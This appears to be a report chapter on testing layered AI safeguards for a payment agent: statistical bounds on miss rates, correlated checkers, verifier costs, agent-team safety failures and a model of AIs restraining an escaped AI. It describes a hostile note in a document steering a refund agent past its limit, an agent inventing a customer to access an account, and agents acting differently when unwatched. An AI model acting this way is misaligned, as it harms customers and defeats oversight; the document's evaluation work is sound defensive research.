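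Comparing results with and without a safeguard also shows how much it contributes, although small tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Srivastava (2026) gives an invented example in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether the evidence justifies deploying an AI system. In the example, 12 of 40 forced failures cause harm without the safeguard, and 1 of 80 does with it. This looks like a 24-fold reduction in the rate of harm, but if we take the unfavourable end of both 95 per cent confidence intervals, the safeguard may still let through 41 per cent of the harm.

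Srivastava's main example, also invented, is a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, a hostile note in a document makes the agent request a refund above its limit. Its reply to the customer can still look fine, so a test that graded only the reply would miss the problem. For payments, the tester should count the money that reaches the dummy account.

If two checkers wrongly approve a bad payment, a two-out-of-three vote will release it. The test should show whether the spending limit caps the loss, whether anyone notices and how long that takes. The company should also cause joint failures it considers unlikely, such as a forged account number in both the invoice and the supplier record. Srivastava advises treating two safeguards as possibly correlated until a test with both degraded shows otherwise. If one fails 10 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent,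 they would fail together 2 per cent of the time if they were independent. Without assuming independence, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent.

The voter is easier to test. Three checkers that can each approve, block or stay silent produce 27 combinations, and the voter should release the payment only for the seven with at least two approvals. The tester should then try to cheat, for example by submitting one checker's approval twice, reusing last month's approval or changing the amount after the vote.

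The last test covers the people who settle disagreements. Srivastava counts human oversight as a safeguard only if someone has measured it by mixing deliberate errors into a realistic workload. A reviewer who can't block or reverse the action doesn't count as a safeguard.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the system catches every bad payment in the test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

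p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the miss rate were higher than about 3/n, a run with no misses would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than that.

| Bad payments tested, with no misses | The miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To claim that the system misses less than 0.1 per cent of bad payments, a company needs to test it on about 3,000 bad payments without a miss. If one payment in a thousand is bad, the company would have to process three million real payments to encounter that many, so it has to create most of the test cases itself. If the system misses one, the same claim needs about 4,700 test cases in total. A company that repairs the system after a miss should start again with new cases, because the repair may work only for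 the old ones.

The trials also have to be independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that test writers often produce many variants from a few templates. If each template has m variants and the results within a template have correlation ρ, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives a rough count of the independent trials. This is the same correction as for the effective number of votes. With 300 templates, ten variants of each, and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 1,600, and the bound rises to 0.19 per cent. A clean run has no misses from which to estimate ρ, but the company can estimate it roughly from the misses each checker made alone.

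Medical researchers use the 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. Similarly, a tester who checks only the system's log may miss payments that the log didn't record.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which discusses when to let an agent act without approval, adds that an agent's failure rate in tests under human review may differ from its rate when nobody is watching. Even at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent per action, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

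None of this covers an attacker who adapts. The bound applies only to payments like those in the test, but an attacker chooses what to send and can reuse whatever works. Adaptive attackers have already defeated layered AI safeguards, as Mohanty and colleagues found with their own three-layer defence.

The company can hire a team to attack the system, but it shouldn't count each attempt as a separate trial. Kaur argues that a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, amount to a single trial. The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how well the team distinguishes weak systems from sound ones. If the team would break 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of sound ones, its failure divides the odds that this system is weak by nine. If it would break 85 per cent of sound systems instead of 10, its failure divides those odds by only 1.5. The company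 can estimate the percentage for weak systems by giving the team a copy with a known weakness. Even then, a new method of attack could change the result.

### The cost of checking every step

Checking also adds overhead to every task. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change bookings or orders. Among other rules, it must confirm the customer's identity before making changes.

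Two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted every task three times in each of three designs, for 2,970 runs in total. In the simplest design, the agent's actions took effect immediately. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and, in a separate role, verified each action before it took effect. In one of these two, the verifier's instructions included explicit safety rules. The agent had up to three attempts at each step, and the system accepted the third even if the verifier rejected it.

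| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier with safety rules | Completed without a violation, no verifier | Completed without a violation, verifier with safety rules | Text processed, compared with no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
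| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The verifier at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process, which largely determines the price, but hardly changed how many tasks they completed. The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule was highest, at 5.3 per cent, when GLM-4-9B did the airline tasks with the verifier but without the extra rules.

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier caught 94 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals in the retail tasks. They attribute the poor results to the agents' failure to find a permitted alternative after a rejection. That explains why many runs failed, but not why nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successful runs contained a violation. The verifier's instructions may be part of the reason. The model's most common violation in these tasks was making up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, it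 invented a customer called John Doe, and the system gave it access to an account. The verifier had instructions to approve any search for a customer's identity, so it would probably have approved that one.

Sah and colleagues suggest having a program reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session's records, though they didn't test this. One model played every role in their study, so it is better evidence about the cost of checking than about independent checkers. A company can limit that cost by holding the full vote only for actions that move money or change a supplier's record.

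### How independence declines

Updates can improve each checker while making their errors more alike. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of bad payments, independently of each other, and either can block a payment. Together they miss 1 per cent. After an update, each misses only 6 per cent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Together they then miss 3.2 per cent, more than three times as many, even though each vendor can truthfully report an improvement.

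This worry is realistic because Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, although they compared different models rather than following one panel over time. So after an update, the company should test the checkers together as well as individually.

Srivastava proposes a register that links each test result to the versions of the models, prompts, tools and data behind it. If a result depends critically on a model, a major update to that model invalidates the result and a minor one requires a retest. Results that don't depend on the model remain valid. A measurement of how often two checkers fail together depends critically on both, so an update to either one invalidates it or requires a retest. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't account for many small changes adding up, and nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions.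 A company can partly check for the effect of accumulated changes by rerunning a fixed set of bad payments every week, which may also reveal an unannounced vendor update.

Staff can also learn to dismiss disagreements, because nearly all the payments referred to them are good. Mixing known bad payments into the queue tests whether a clerk is still checking, but the 3/n rule applies here too, so a clerk who catches all 29 planted payments might still miss one bad payment in ten.

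Training alone may not help much. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes research on over-reliance on automated advice. In one healthcare study, people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it the most. Making participants accountable for their performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce over-reliance. Dismissing an alarm is a slightly different mistake, but it seems reasonable to record who released each disputed payment and tell them later whether the payment was bad.

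### When every agent leaves safety to the others

People in a group sometimes fail to act because each expects someone else to. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and something similar can happen among AI agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents could behave less safely than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why.

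One of their tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

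With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the team's results on another task.

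Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams often did all three less than single agents did. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did, but only 4 points more after adjusting for these behaviours. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to account for about 84 per cent of the gap on this task. On the recommender task, it accounted for 16 per cent, which could be due to chance.

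Having agents review one another's work didn't consistently help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were responsible for safety didn't consistently help either. A group chat helped some models but not others.

Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the programmers more cautious rather than getting them to test more. Using both raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, though Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short of the single agent on the recommender. An independent ethics lead also helped Opus 4.1 in a third set of tasks, writing consulting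 proposals.

These results may only partly apply to payment checkers, who judge a finished draft separately, because the agents were building something together. Still, a company has little reason to tell a checker that two others will look at the same payment. It should also give one person the job of testing the complete system and the authority to stop it.

### When more copies stop helping

The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* models a more extreme case, in which many superhuman AIs look out for different people and restrain any AI that gets out of control. It assumes developers have already largely solved the problem of giving each AI the right aims.

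Each of n AIs has a capability drawn independently from the same distribution, and a small probability of going out of control, 5 per cent on average. The others can stop it if their combined strength exceeds its capability. If the M strongest of the others work together, their combined strength is

a × (the sum of their capabilities) / Mᶜ.

The group chooses the M that makes this largest. The number c measures how much strength the group loses by working together. If c is 0, the members' strengths add up. If c is 1 or more, a group is no stronger than its strongest member, so extra copies don't help, and they can do harm if more capable AIs are more likely to go out of control. A value of a below 1 means the escaping AI has an advantage, for example because it can hide its plans. The post treats a and c as uncertain and calculates the risk over a range of values, with c between 0 and 1 and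 a usually below 1.

It also assumes that improvements compound, so the AIs' capabilities spread further apart over time. Early on, an AI one standard deviation above the typical one is about 2.7 times as capable. The probability that an AI escapes control is then at most 15 per cent in 95 per cent of the simulated cases with ten AIs, and very likely at most 1 per cent with 200. Later, an AI one standard deviation above the typical one is about 24 times as capable. The strongest can then outmatch many of the others combined, and a risk above 10 per cent remains quite likely even with 200 AIs.

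These figures depend on rough guesses, as the post acknowledges. It also doesn't settle what happens if several AIs escape together or their capabilities aren't independent. It assumes that each AI goes out of control independently, which is especially doubtful for copies of one model because they would share any flaw. The post's model doesn't describe a payment vote, where a weak checker can still block a strong agent. But it is still a reason to watch for a similar gap, which could open if a company keeps upgrading the agent that drafts payments and leaves the checkers unchanged.

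### The records to ask for

A reviewer can't assume that banking rules already require evidence on all this. *Model Risk Management*, an April 2026 bulletin from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced new guidance for banks, which isn't enforceable. The guidance covers testing, monitoring and products from outside vendors, but excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as rule-based software that involves no statistical, economic or financial theory. These exclusions appear to apply to every part of the payment system, including the language models, the portal program and the voter.

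For the payment system, the reviewer should ask for these records:

| Record | What it should show | A reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Which faults and attackers the system must withstand, and which test supports each assumption | No test covers a captured checker |
| Shared parts | The underlying model, supplier, server and source of evidence for the agent and each checker | Both vendors use the same model |
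| Test results | The number and variety of bad payments, all misses, and who ran the tests | "No misses", without the number of trials |
| Failure drills | What happened with each checker off, with two wrong, and with forged or repeated votes | The drills used a simplified copy of the system |
| Decision log | The exact payment, each verdict, the software versions and the final decision | Nobody can reconstruct last month's votes |
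| Disagreements | Who settled each one, how long it took, and whether the payment later proved bad | One person releases nearly all of them within seconds |
| Changes | Every update since the tests, and which results it made invalid | The latest joint test is older than one of the models |
| Authority | Who can stop payments, and when they last practised doing so | Only the vendor can switch the agent off |

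Suppose the company claims that its system misses fewer than 0.1 per cent of bad payments, and shows the reviewer a test in which it caught all 3,000 forged invoices. The reviewer finds in the test record that the invoices came from 300 templates, so the upper bound on the miss rate is nearer 0.19 per cent. The test included only forged invoices, so it provides no evidence about whether the system would catch a tampered supplier record. The reviewer also finds in the list of changes that one vendor replaced its model a month after the test. According to the log, one clerk settled all 400 disagreements last quarter and released the payment each time.

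The reviewer should reject the claim for the current system. The company could keep using the system with a low payment limit and independent confirmation of every new account number while it reruns the joint tests with more varied forgeries, including altered supplier records. It should also plant bad payments among the clerk's cases. The 400 releases may all have been correct, but the company can't confirm that from the log without checking where the money went.
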